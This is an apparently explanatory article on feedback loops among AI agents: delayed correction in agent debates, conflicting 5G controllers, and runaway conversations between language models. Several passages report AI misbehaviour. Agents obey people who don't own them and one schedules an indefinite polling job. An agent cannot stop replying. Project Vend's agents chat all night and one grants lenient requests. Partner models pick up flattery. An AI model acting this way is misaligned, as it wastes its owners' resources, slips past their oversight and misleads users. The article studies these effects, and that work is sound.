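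Late debate messages reduce the same margin. If debate and verification have the same delay, Itkin's model adds their strengths and applies the simple ceiling to the sum. The debate in the example removes 0.6 of the disagreement in a round, so at a two-round delay only 0.018 of the 0.618 ceiling remains for the verifier. Delayed debate can destabilise the group even without a verifier. In one of Itkin's cases, a debate that would shrink an error to 7/27 of its size in one round makes the error grow when its messages arrive two rounds late. This assumes that each agent compares its own old belief with its neighbours' old beliefs; if agents used their own current beliefs instead, the equation would be different.

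The preprint also gives a rule for placing a limited number of correctors. It adds them one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how widely errors spread, and Itkin proves that it achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction. The proof doesn't cover the mean-square error under a constant push, or random noise in the delayed loop, and Itkin has not tried the rule on language models. In an example from the June version, with eight correctors among 15 agents, the rule cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, but random placement did almost as well, cutting it to 2.5.

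### What the experiments measured

Itkin's simulation, which contains no language model, replaces the verifier's straight-line response with one that levels off for large errors, and raises the response's strength until the swings stop dying out. This happened at 1.017 times the predicted ceiling for delays of one, two and three rounds. The identical ratio at all three delays suggests that the excess comes from the spacing between the strengths tried. Itkin attributed it to the levelling off in June, but in the revision claims agreement only to within that spacing. The simulation confirms that the linear formula predicts where the loop becomes unstable with this curved response.

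The second experiment used six open models. Three agents running the same model estimated the numerical answer to a quiz question, which the experimenter knew. In each round, an external program took an agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the error from some rounds earlier, and showed the agent the result as a suggestion, along with its peers' estimates. The prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and not use outside knowledge. Each model had 24 runs per condition (eight questions, three times each). Itkin counted an overshoot when the group's average estimate was clearly above the true value at one point and clearly below it at another.

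| Model | Runs with overshoot at lag 5 | Runs with overshoot at lag 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 96% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% | 0% |

The correction strength of 0.5 is above the stability ceiling of 0.285 at lag five and far below the ceiling of 2 at lag zero, so the difference between the two lags is in the predicted direction. Qwen3.6-35B's estimates also varied nearly five times as much at lag five as at lag zero, and in five of the six models, variability was higher at lag five on all eight questions.

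Overshoot is a weak sign of instability, though. At lag five, the ideal recurrence overshoots at any correction strength above 0.067, including strengths at which it settles. Each run lasted only 22 states, about one cycle at the stability ceiling, which was too short to show whether the swings would persist. An agent that copied the suggestions exactly would have swung to 4.6 times its initial error within those 22 states. The June version reports much smaller swings in the debates than in the ideal recurrence, so the models did not follow the recurrence exactly.

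Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Itkin ran a larger study on ordinary factual questions. It used 200 questions from PsiloQA, a set built for research on hallucinations, and 200 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Three free agents debated with four peers that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the same model checked the free agents' answers against supplied evidence, either immediately or five rounds late. Each question was run under both conditions, for a total of 800 trajectories of 48 states and 226,800 requests to the model.

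Itkin measured how much the share of wrong agents fluctuated over the last 24 states. About a fifth of the answers in that period had no score, nearly all because an agent had declined to answer. Itkin therefore calculated the most extreme results that any scoring of the unscored answers could give. The average change in fluctuation at the longer lag was between −0.21 and 0.21 on PsiloQA and between −0.14 and 0.13 on TruthfulQA. These ranges are wide, since the fluctuation can't exceed 0.5, and both allow a rise or a fall.

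A second analysis, which Itkin designed after seeing earlier results, treated refusals as a separate kind of answer. Refusals on TruthfulQA were 1.2 percentage points less common at lag five. The fluctuation in wrong answers changed by 0.003 or less on both sets, with intervals that include zero. This result is less informative because the study had no runs without a verifier, so it is unclear how much the verifier influenced the agents in either condition. An AI assistant that had already seen the aggregate results also judged many of the answers that an automatic scorer had left undecided. The study neither established nor ruled out a change in error variability.

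### The indexing error and the withdrawn claims

The code for the numeric test miscounted the delay. It computed state t from the current estimate at t − 1 but counted back from t to find the old estimate, so a saved label of 6 meant a real lag of five and a label of 1 meant no lag. The June version compared its results with the ceilings for delays of six and one, about 0.24 and 1. The main contrast still holds because 0.5 is on the same side of each corrected ceiling. However, Itkin's claim that the loop was stable only when both strength and delay were small is wrong. A strength of 1.5 at the shortest lag is also stable, since each step then multiplies the error by −0.5. The code now counts correctly, but Itkin reports no new runs of the numeric test with it.

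The revision also shows that the five-model result came from a different analysis than the one the original script specified. The planned analysis kept only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount. Two of the five models had no such runs at the short lag, so the planned comparison can't be made for them. Itkin kept no raw responses from the test, and the surviving records are inconsistent about whether each debate included one faulty peer or three.

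In June, Itkin had also argued that factual debates do not oscillate because a distance from the truth can't fall below zero. The revision withdraws this argument and gives a counterexample in which a faulty agent keeps pushing and a quantity that can't go negative cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever. Itkin now treats the earlier factual experiments as inconclusive, partly because their samples were small and selected. He no longer claims that deployed agents are more stable than the linear model, or that equal delays in debate and verification are the worst case. The revision also withdraws a statistical check that was presented in June as recovering the model's coefficients from the logs, because the figures measured something else.

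### Why ordinary fact-checking may behave differently

The numeric test shows that language models can transmit a delayed correction when told to follow it. The program that supplied the correction knew the right answer and could request the removal of exactly half of an old error, but an ordinary checking agent may be wrong, and the agent it corrects may ignore it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) describes an agent's response to earlier output as two linked decisions about whether to treat the output as authoritative and what to write given that choice. Neither decision corresponds to correcting a fixed share β of an error.

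Whether a delayed correction causes oscillation also depends on its form. The recurrence oscillates because the agent applies a change calculated for an old state to a new one. An instruction such as "cut spending by £40" goes out of date when spending changes, but a fact such as "the bridge opened in 1932" stays correct, so an agent that adopts it will be right however late the correction arrives. Checkers that send instructions such as "shorten this" or "sound less certain" are more likely to produce the oscillation in Itkin's model than checkers that supply facts.

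Late fact-checking can also do harm without a feedback loop. *The Hallucination Snowball* studies language models that pass their work down a line. When checking came only at the end, 58.4 per cent of false claims survived. With the same checking tools at the handovers between stages, 16.2 per cent survived. Errors got through the late check because later stages had already built on them.

The delayed recurrence seems more likely to apply when agents adjust quantities. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), language-model agents play the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise in which each agent orders stock from the next and waits a fixed time for the results. After customer demand doubled in the fourth round, the agents kept over- and under-reacting for more than ten rounds. When they also told each other how their orders would change under different conditions, the chain settled in three or four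 rounds. The agents and the network were the same in both cases, so missing information caused at least part of the oscillation. The comparison doesn't show how much of it came from delay.

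## Agents with opposed goals on a shared resource

Two agents that never exchange a message can still form a feedback loop if they control the same resource. Abdelzaher's tutorial slides, *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior* (2008), give an example from web servers. A power program slows the processor when the server has little to do, and an admission program turns requests away when responses become slow. Each works well alone. When both run, the power program slows the processor, responses take longer, and the admission program turns requests away. This leaves the server with even less to do, so the power program slows the processor further. Abdelzaher looks for such conflicts by marking every effect plus or minus and multiplying the signs around each loop. Each program's own loop is negative, but the loop that runs through both is positive and can run away if its gain is high enough.

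The same problem now arises in mobile networks. An industry architecture called O-RAN lets programs from different vendors control base stations, so one company's energy-saving agent may adjust the same radio capacity as another company's performance agent.

### An experiment on a 5G test network

Natanzi and Tang (September 2026) tested two agents with opposed goals on a 5G test network. The base station and two user devices ran as software on one server, with a simulator in place of the radio link. The base station divided its capacity into 51 resource blocks. Each device belonged to its own slice, a virtual network with a quota of blocks. Slice 1 had a latency target of at most 18 milliseconds, and slice 2 had a throughput target of at least 8 megabits per second.

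The latency agent raises slice 1's quota to reduce its latency. The energy agent lowers the cap on total blocks to save power. At the start, slice 1 had 22 blocks, slice 2 had 18, and the cap was 48. Both agents act every five seconds, in steps of two blocks. Each gets information about the other only through the network measurements they both read.

Both agents follow fixed rules, and neither contains a language model. Natanzi and Tang argue that the instability requires only opposed responses to shared variables and a delay, and that simple rules can produce both. They plan to repeat the test with a reinforcement learner or a planner built on a language model. Until someone runs such a test, the experiment is evidence about this kind of coupling and only indirectly about language-model agents.

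The experiment compared four regimes: no agents, the latency agent alone, both agents, and both agents with an arbiter that can reject their proposals. Each regime had five runs of 360 seconds. For the first 60 seconds, each device received 15 megabits per second of traffic. Device 1's traffic then twice rose to 22 megabits per second for 90 seconds and fell back to 15 for 60 seconds.

| | No agents | Latency agent alone | Both agents | Both with arbiter |
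|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing of slice 1's quota (blocks) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Swing of the cap (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing of the cap in the second load cycle (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Slice 2 below its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Slice 1 above its latency target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The swings are averages over the five runs, excluding the first 40 seconds, when every regime was settling. The percentages are shares of measurement windows. Natanzi and Tang conclude from the contrast between the middle two columns that the destabilising behaviour arises only when the two agents interact.

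### Which harm needs both agents

The zero for the latency agent alone is weak support for that conclusion, because only the energy agent can move the cap. A run with the energy agent alone would be a more informative comparison, but Natanzi and Tang report none. That agent might well move the cap by itself, because its rule depends on how much of the capacity is in use and the script changes the load.

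The energy agent might even oscillate by itself, because it has its own negative feedback loop. A smaller cap raises utilisation, which could lead the agent to enlarge the cap again. *Discrete time piecewise affine models of genetic regulatory networks* (Coutinho, Fernandez and colleagues, 2018) analyses the simplest loop of this kind, a gene that switches itself off when its product exceeds a threshold. The level of the product oscillates permanently if the loop has a delay and otherwise settles at the threshold.

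The throughput figures are more direct evidence against the claim. Slice 2 missed its target in 55.0 per cent of windows when the latency agent ran alone and in 40.2 per cent when both agents ran. The starvation therefore occurs without the energy agent, and was less frequent with it. While starving slice 2, the latency agent barely helped slice 1, whose violations fell only from 82.8 to 81.7 per cent. Natanzi and Tang attribute the high rate in every regime to noise in the simulated radio. If more blocks barely reduce latency, an agent that responds to high latency by adding blocks will tend to keep adding them.

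Some of the starvation may also come from the simulator. In a calibration test with one device, 13 blocks carried 17.0 megabits per second. At that rate, slice 2 would have missed its target only if it had dropped from 18 blocks to about 6. Natanzi and Tang had found that with two devices, one could starve because of the computing load of the simulated radio, mostly under heavy traffic but sometimes at lower loads when the quotas were uneven. They kept the traffic within a range they had checked, and processor use averaged near 10 per cent. But the latency agent makes the quotas uneven by design, so this explanation remains possible.

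The average of 2.0 blocks in the second load cycle is also weaker evidence of recurrence than it appears, because the five runs gave 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks. Two blocks is a single step by the energy agent, so the cap did not move in two runs, moved by the minimum in two, and moved substantially in one.

The experiment still shows that two uncoordinated agents kept changing the shared cap after the start of the run while slice 2 was badly served, and that an arbiter nearly eliminated both problems. The agents also affected each other, but this made slice 1's quota steadier. Its swing was 19.0 blocks with the latency agent alone and 10.4 with both. The experiment doesn't establish that the two agents together do harm that they wouldn't do separately.

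Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, tested a similar pair, an energy-saving program and a throughput program that changed the same allocation in steps of three blocks. They ran each program alone and then both together at three combinations of speeds, on a testbed that emulates radio conditions in the centre of Rome. Since each command overrides the one before it, they predicted the joint results by averaging the solo results, weighted by how often each program acted. If the energy program acts every 2 seconds and the throughput program every 10, the energy program's solo result gets five-sixths of the weight.

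The blend predicted throughput well. The largest vertical gap between the predicted and measured cumulative distribution curves was at most 0.17, on a scale from 0 for identical curves to 1, compared with 0.34 between the two solo curves. An operator could therefore have worked out most of the joint outcome for throughput from the solo runs. For the allocation of blocks, the gap between prediction and measurement reached 0.45 when the energy program acted more often. The paper attributes this to that program's own rule, which guarantees enough blocks to meet requests and changes the allocation in small steps, so the allocation rarely got very low.

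This comparison can't show whether the pair oscillated, because a distribution doesn't record the order of events. An allocation that stays high for five minutes and low for five minutes has the same distribution as one that alternates between those two levels every second. Brach del Prever and colleagues also warn that the blend may become less accurate when feedback between the programs is strong.

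### Why opposed responses alone do not produce a cycle

Natanzi and Tang explain the movement of the cap with a proposition about opposed responses to a shared state under delay, but they only sketch the proof. A lower cap leads to a larger quota, which in turn leads to a lower cap. Both responses are decreasing, so the feedback is positive.

Suppose each agent responds to a one-block deviation in the other's variable by moving its own variable 1.2 blocks in the opposite direction. If the agents take turns, the loop gain is −1.2 × −1.2, or 1.44, and a cap that starts too low keeps falling while the quota keeps rising, until both reach their limits and stay there. If the responses were weak enough to bring the gain below one, the deviations would die out, also without producing a cycle.

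The quota and the cap can cycle if both agents act at the same moment, each responding to the other's last value. If both values start 2 blocks above the fixed point, they drop to 2.4 below it, rise to 2.9 above it and fall to 3.5 below it. Once they reach their limits, the swing stops growing and continues as a limit cycle. If one value starts above the fixed point and the other below it, the same rules still produce the runaway.

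One move out of turn can end this kind of cycle. Suppose both variables are at their upper limits and the latency agent acts slightly early. The quota drops to its lower limit, and the energy agent responds by leaving the cap high. After that, neither agent has a reason to change its setting. *Synchrony in a Boolean network model of the L-arabinose operon* (2016) describes the same effect in a network whose parts are either on or off. The network has a two-step cycle when all parts update together but ends in a fixed point when they update in random order, so the paper calls the cycle "an artifact of synchrony".

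Competing companies are a well-studied parallel. In a standard model where companies choose how much to produce, each cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit its rivals make. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the companies reach an equilibrium if they adjust one at a time. It proves that if they all adjust at once, they reach either an equilibrium or a two-round cycle, at least when the price falls linearly with total output. When n companies adjust at once and all start the same amount above their equilibrium output, each round multiplies that excess by −(n − 1)/2. The factor is −0.5 for two companies, so they settle, and −1 for three, so they keep swinging. For four it is −1.5, so the swings grow until output can't fall any further.

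Delay can have the same effect as simultaneous moves, because each agent again acts before it sees the other's response. Coutinho and colleagues study two genes that switch each other off. Whatever the delay, the pair has two stable states, each with one gene on and the other off. With a delay, the pair can also cycle between both genes being high and both being low. Whether it does depends on where it starts. If each gene keeps 30 per cent of its level from one step to the next and the thresholds are at half the maximum, both genes alternate between about 0.77 and 0.23 of the maximum. The cycle shrinks to a point as the delay approaches zero.

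It isn't clear that the 5G network met these conditions. Natanzi and Tang estimate the loop delay at about 7 seconds, including the 5 seconds between an agent's decisions. Measurement takes about 1 second. Enforcement takes 0.27 seconds, the smallest part of the delay, although they call it the bottleneck. A change should therefore show up in the measurements before the next decision. A cycle would then require both agents to decide at nearly the same time. Starting them 2.5 seconds apart would test this, since a cycle that depends on simultaneous decisions should disappear.

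The size of the swings doesn't suggest a lasting cycle either. The cap moved by 18.8 blocks over the whole run, 8.4 after the first 40 seconds, and 2.0 in the second load cycle. In a limit cycle, the swings would have stayed about the same size. These averages fit better with a cap that moved to a new level early and then mostly stayed there.

### What the arbiter contributed

Natanzi and Tang's arbiter, AURA, checks each proposed change before it reaches the base station. The feasibility check requires the two quotas to total no more than the cap after the change. The dwell-time check requires at least 8 seconds since the last change to the same variable. The deadband check rejects changes too small to matter, here less than one block. Proposals that would restore slice 1's latency have priority. The convergence result for AURA requires the dwell time to exceed the loop delay, so the test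 software does not start an arbitrated run that breaks this condition.

AURA rejected 548 proposals over the five runs. The feasibility check accounted for 537 of them, dwell time for 11 and the deadband for none. The deadband could not have rejected anything, since the agents always moved in steps of two blocks. It is hard to know whether the other two made any difference without a run with only the feasibility check active.

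The settled state helps explain these numbers. Natanzi and Tang give it as 26 blocks for slice 1, 18 for slice 2 and a cap of 44. Since 26 and 18 add up to 44, slice 1's quota could not rise and the cap could not fall. Natanzi and Tang attribute the rejections mainly to the energy agent's attempts to lower the cap. But an agent acting every five seconds has about 72 turns in a run, or 360 in five runs. Unless the energy agent could make several proposals in one turn, about 180 of the 537 rejections must have come from the latency agent. AURA seems to have stopped the movement largely by holding the two agents in a deadlock rather than by damping the swing.

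Under AURA, slice 2's violations fell to 0.3 per cent, but slice 1's latency violations rose to 92.9 per cent, the highest rate of the four regimes. Slice 1 had more blocks under AURA than in the regime without agents, so a smaller quota can't explain the rise. When Natanzi and Tang ran the network without agents and fixed the quotas and cap at AURA's settled values, slice 1's violations were 87.0 per cent. They suggest that the gap of about 6 points may come from the repeated rewriting of the quota table, but with five runs the two sets of results overlap.

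The proposed remedy is to let an agent request a larger quota and a larger cap together. AURA currently evaluates one variable at a time, so it rejects a quota increase that would be feasible if the cap rose with it. Combined requests would break the deadlock, but they might not improve latency, because the latency agent achieved little even when it ran alone and was free to take more blocks.

### Opposed goals that can both be met

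Agents can push in opposite directions without being in conflict. In *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026) model agents that act only when a measurement leaves an acceptable range (a deadband). A throughput agent adds blocks when throughput is too low, and an energy agent removes them when throughput is higher than necessary. If the two ranges overlap, neither agent acts while throughput is within the overlap. Two agents that monitor the same quantity have overlapping ranges only if their targets differ by no more than the sum of their tolerances. With more agents, it is enough to check every pair, because ranges on a line that all overlap in pairs share at least one point.

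Zolghadr and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated network. Each agent accepted throughput within 10 megabits per second of its target, so the two ranges overlapped when the targets were no more than 20 apart. The simulation measured how far throughput fell outside each agent's range, as a percentage of the nearest limit, averaged over time and both agents. With targets up to 17 apart, the agents shared control without an arbiter, and the average deviation stayed below 0.2 per cent. Between 18 and 20, it rose to about 5.8 per cent even though the ranges still overlapped. The base station offered only six allocations, and none produced a throughput inside the narrow overlap.

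Once the ranges no longer overlapped, the method of Zolghadr and colleagues gave the energy agent priority. The throughput agent then missed its goal, and at a separation of 25 the combined figure was about 26 per cent. When the goals were compatible, giving one agent priority did worse than shared control. In a test with 50 users, the figure was about 4 per cent with priority and 0.2 per cent with shared control. With 30 users or fewer, there was too little traffic to reach the shared range, and every method did badly.

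In the 5G experiment, slice 1 exceeded its latency target in more than 80 per cent of windows even when no agent was running, so the latency agent would seldom have had reason to stop acting, with or without the energy agent. An operator could have discovered this problem with the target before adding the energy agent. The method of Zolghadr and colleagues would not have revealed it, because it compares the agents' targets with each other and does not check whether the network can meet them. They leave that check, and the behaviour of incompatible agents in a closed loop, to future work.

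## Positive feedback in conversations between language models

The two agents on the 5G network had only 51 resource blocks to divide, which limited how far the feedback could go. Text has no such natural limit. When language models talk to each other, they can send more and more messages, and the messages can become warmer, more certain or stranger. Either can happen without the other. Two agents that keep thanking each other may fill a server with messages that hardly change. A conversation can also end up very far from where it began after only 30 messages.

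### How many messages one message causes

Let r be the average number of further messages that one message triggers. An opening message leads to r replies on average, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below one, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, an opening message leads to 10 messages in total, including itself. With r = 0.99, it leads to 100. The same sum gives the total effect of a disturbance that repeatedly travels around a loop with a gain of r. Epidemiologists call the equivalent of r for infections the reproduction number.

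When two agents can only answer each other, one reply at a time, r is the probability that a message gets a reply. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 would be hard to notice in any single exchange, but it makes the average conversation ten times as long. Individual lengths also vary widely. With r = 0.99, about one conversation in 10 ends within 10 messages, and about one in 20 goes on past 300.

At r = 1, the formula no longer applies. If both agents send exactly one reply to every message, the conversation never ends. If the number of replies varies around an average of one, every conversation eventually ends, but the expected total number of messages is infinite because a few conversations are extremely long. When r is above 1, some conversations never end, and those grow on average by a factor of r with each round of replies.

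Two agents that take turns can't exceed r = 1, but a group can. Suppose four agents share a channel, and each answers any message from another agent with a probability of 0.3. Every message has three readers, so it draws 0.9 replies on average, and r is 0.9. Adding a fifth agent with the same reply probability raises r to 1.2, even though the original four haven't changed their policies. About 60 per cent of conversations then still die out, and the rest grow until a budget or a rate limit stops them.

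The cost of running a conversation can grow faster than the number of messages. If an agent rereads the whole conversation before each reply, the amount of text it processes rises roughly with the square of the conversation's length. For example, agents that exchange a hundred messages of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) write 20,000 tokens but read about 990,000.

### Reply loops between deployed agents

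In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to probe agents that had their own email accounts and a shared server on the chat service Discord. Their case study of loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. Without the user, the exchange would presumably have died out, which would mean that r was below one. If each burst averaged five messages, for example, r was about 0.8.

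The researchers then had a person who did not own the agents try to start a loop. When this person asked another agent, Ash, to compare notes with Flux, the conversation ended by itself after about six minutes, even though Flux had mistaken its own messages for those of a second Flux. A lasting loop formed only when the person told both agents to reply to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. It ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

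An instruction to answer every message sets r to one, so the nine-day loop is better evidence that agents obey people who don't own them than that agents fall into loops on their own. The loop used only roughly 280 tokens an hour, so an owner watching for a surge in use might well have missed it. Shapira and colleagues don't report how much money it cost.

Agents may also lack a way to stop. In another of the case studies, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered each time someone new addressed it. Its software had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Saying goodbye does not lower r if the harness calls the model again for every message that arrives. A hop limit would cap the number of replies in a chain regardless of what the agents wrote.

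The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an unplanned feedback loop between two agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in its office. It then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and had Claudius report to it in a chat channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and that their conversation had spiralled into talk of "eternal transcendence".

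In one message, Cash mentions 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this is the agent's own figure, the same message claims an "infinite pipeline" of business, and Anthropic gives neither a measured duration nor a cost. The published excerpt helps explain why the exchange continued. Both agents wrote closing messages, which drew replies like any other message. Cash declares an ultimate final achievement, and Claudius answers with what it calls the "ultimate final response and conclusion".

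Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic eventually curbed the nightly conversations with more forceful prompts.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic had already seen conversations drift this way in its own tests, which it described in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them almost no direction beyond prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations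 had reached themes of cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The 90 to 100 per cent figure applies only to the first phase, and the card gives no exact figure for the last phase.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared in only a sixth of them, but one conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the experiments recalled that all the conversations followed a very similar course but differed in flavour and in where exactly they ended.

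Similar endings from similar prompts are weak evidence of an attractor. Anthropic's automated safety tests are stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and the model still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of those conversations. Anthropic reports that it had not intentionally trained for this state and had seen no comparable one.

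When the two instances could end the conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. If the chance of stopping were the same at every turn, an average of seven turns would correspond to an r of about 0.86. So a lower r also kept the content within bounds by giving it less time to develop.

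#### The explanation by mutual intensification

The best-known explanation is that each instance returns a slightly intensified version of what it received. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) credits this explanation to the blogger Scott Alexander. His post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten) starts with a simpler loop, games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which usually end in monstrous racial caricatures.

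An invented rule shows how this could work. Put the warmth of a message on a scale where 0 is neutral, and suppose that a message of warmth w draws a reply of warmth

30w/(25 + w)

A mildly friendly message at 0.5 then gets a reply at 0.59, and the next reply is at 0.69. At first, each reply is nearly a fifth warmer than the message before it, but the increase shrinks as the writers run out of stronger language. At a warmth of 5, the reply is exactly as warm as the message. Starting from 0.5, the conversation reaches 1.4 after seven replies and 4.8 after thirty.

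This loop has two fixed points, one at neutral and one at a warmth of 5. Near neutral, each reply multiplies a small deviation by 1.2, so the loop gain over a round trip of two replies is 1.44 and the neutral state is unstable. Near a warmth of 5, each reply multiplies a small deviation by 0.83, so the loop gain is 0.69 and the state is stable. Positive feedback therefore drives the conversation away from neutral until it settles at a warmth of 5.

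The rule fits the rough timing of the transcripts, but so would other rules. Ko and Geiping also mention an account in which a model without a human partner falls back on the character that its training reinforced most. Under that account, each instance might drift towards the same themes whatever the other wrote, without any intensification. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by sending one instance scripted messages of varying warmth and checking whether its replies are consistently warmer than the messages. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In June 2026, Ko and Geiping still described the intensification account as a potential explanation and the phenomenon as poorly understood.

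#### Later Claude models

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports a similar experiment on several models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Endings in bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation.

| Model | How many conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss: capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
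| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exchanges of single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The 32 per cent for Opus 4.1 is not directly comparable with "most" in the 2025 card, because that card described the final phase more loosely. The most common topic also changed, from consciousness for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to performativity for Opus 4.6 and uncertainty for Mythos Preview.

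Newer models' conversations no longer settle into bliss, but most still settle into some pattern, perhaps partly because the test forces the models to keep replying. A typical pair of Mythos Preview instances tried to conclude, exchanged thanks and emoji, and then had turns left to fill. An agent that has nothing more to write but can't stop can either send something very short or comment on its situation, and these are now the two dominant endings. Repeating the newer test with both instances free to leave would show how much of the pattern depends on forced replies.

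### Which model moves the other

In these experiments, a model talked to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping tested both this setup, called self-play, and mixed play, in which the two agents ran on different models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one agent assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. They converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. An agent's endpoint is the resulting embedding of its last reply.

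In self-play, the models' replies began in a shared region, then each model's replies gradually moved towards their own region. This also happened when both agents had neutral roles, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins".

#### The basin separation score

To measure how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model. They divide it by the model's own spread, the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre, and treat a score above one as a sign that the model's region is separate from its neighbour's. The scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

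However, the score can't fall below one. Expanding the squared distances gives

score = 1 + (the other model's spread + squared distance between the two centres) / own spread

Two models with identical endpoints would therefore score 2, which is more than Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano or Claude Opus scored. When calculated from the published spreads, the squared distance between centres is larger than a model's own spread for only two of the eight models, Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku. The other regions may still be separate, because groups of points in 384 dimensions can be distinct even when their centres are fairly close. But the score doesn't establish separation, so the evidence for it has to come from the plots and the repeated runs.

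An attractor draws in conversations from many starting points, so conversations on different topics should get closer together as they go on. They did for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. For the other five models, replies on different topics were more spread out at the end than in the first turn. Those models may well have a recognisable manner without their conversations converging on a particular state.

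#### Pull, and how it differs from gain

For mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping draw a line from model A's endpoint in self-play, s_A, to model B's, s_B, on the same topic. If m_A is where A ends up when it debates B, the pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A value of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint along this line, and a value of 1 means that it moved the full distance. Claude Haiku was pulled least, at 0.27 on average. Its partners also moved towards it more than it moved towards them, by about 0.5 for Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash but only 0.04 for Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano was pulled most, at 0.67, though its only partner in the list of pairs is GPT-4o mini. On average, mixed play shortened the distance between two models' endpoints by 23.6 per cent. The reduction was 68 per cent for the two small GPT models, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended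 up slightly further apart.

Pull resembles a coupling strength, but it compares where whole debates ended, whereas loop gain describes how much a small change in one message alters the messages that follow. An agent with a pull of 0.5 might have moved halfway to its partner by the third turn and stayed there, or might still have been moving when the debate stopped. The first loop could be stable and the second unstable, even though the agent's pull is the same in both.

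On average, every model moved further sideways than towards its partner. The sideways displacement averaged between 0.73 and 0.89 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints. Some of it must be ordinary variation between runs, since a random shift in 384 dimensions will be almost entirely perpendicular to any given line.

Pull also doesn't measure persuasion. After every turn, each agent reported its position on a scale from 1 to 5. Grok's replies grew more similar to its partners' while its stated position stayed apart from theirs. The influence is easier to see in style. Another language model rated the replies, and Claude Haiku's stood out for comments on the conversation itself. Its partners made more such comments with it than in self-play. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite similarly increased their partners' flattery.

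When two copies of a model discussed a topic in neutral roles, their stated positions levelled off at a value typical of that model and did not become steadily more extreme. This is relevant to the intensification account because it shows that two copies of a model don't amplify every tendency they share. It doesn't test the bliss pattern, which concerns warmth and subject matter.

### Cycles and drift in repeated rewriting

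Conversations can also settle into alternating between two states. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, rather than the texts spreading out over the many possible wordings. In one example, GPT-4o mini kept switching between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and calling it a "protection".

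Wang and colleagues score this as 1 minus the average edit distance (scaled from 0 to 1) between each version and the one two steps before. In English, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that stopped changing would score 1, so a high score alone does not prove a cycle. Comparing all rounds with each other gives better evidence, because even rounds resembled each other, as did odd rounds.

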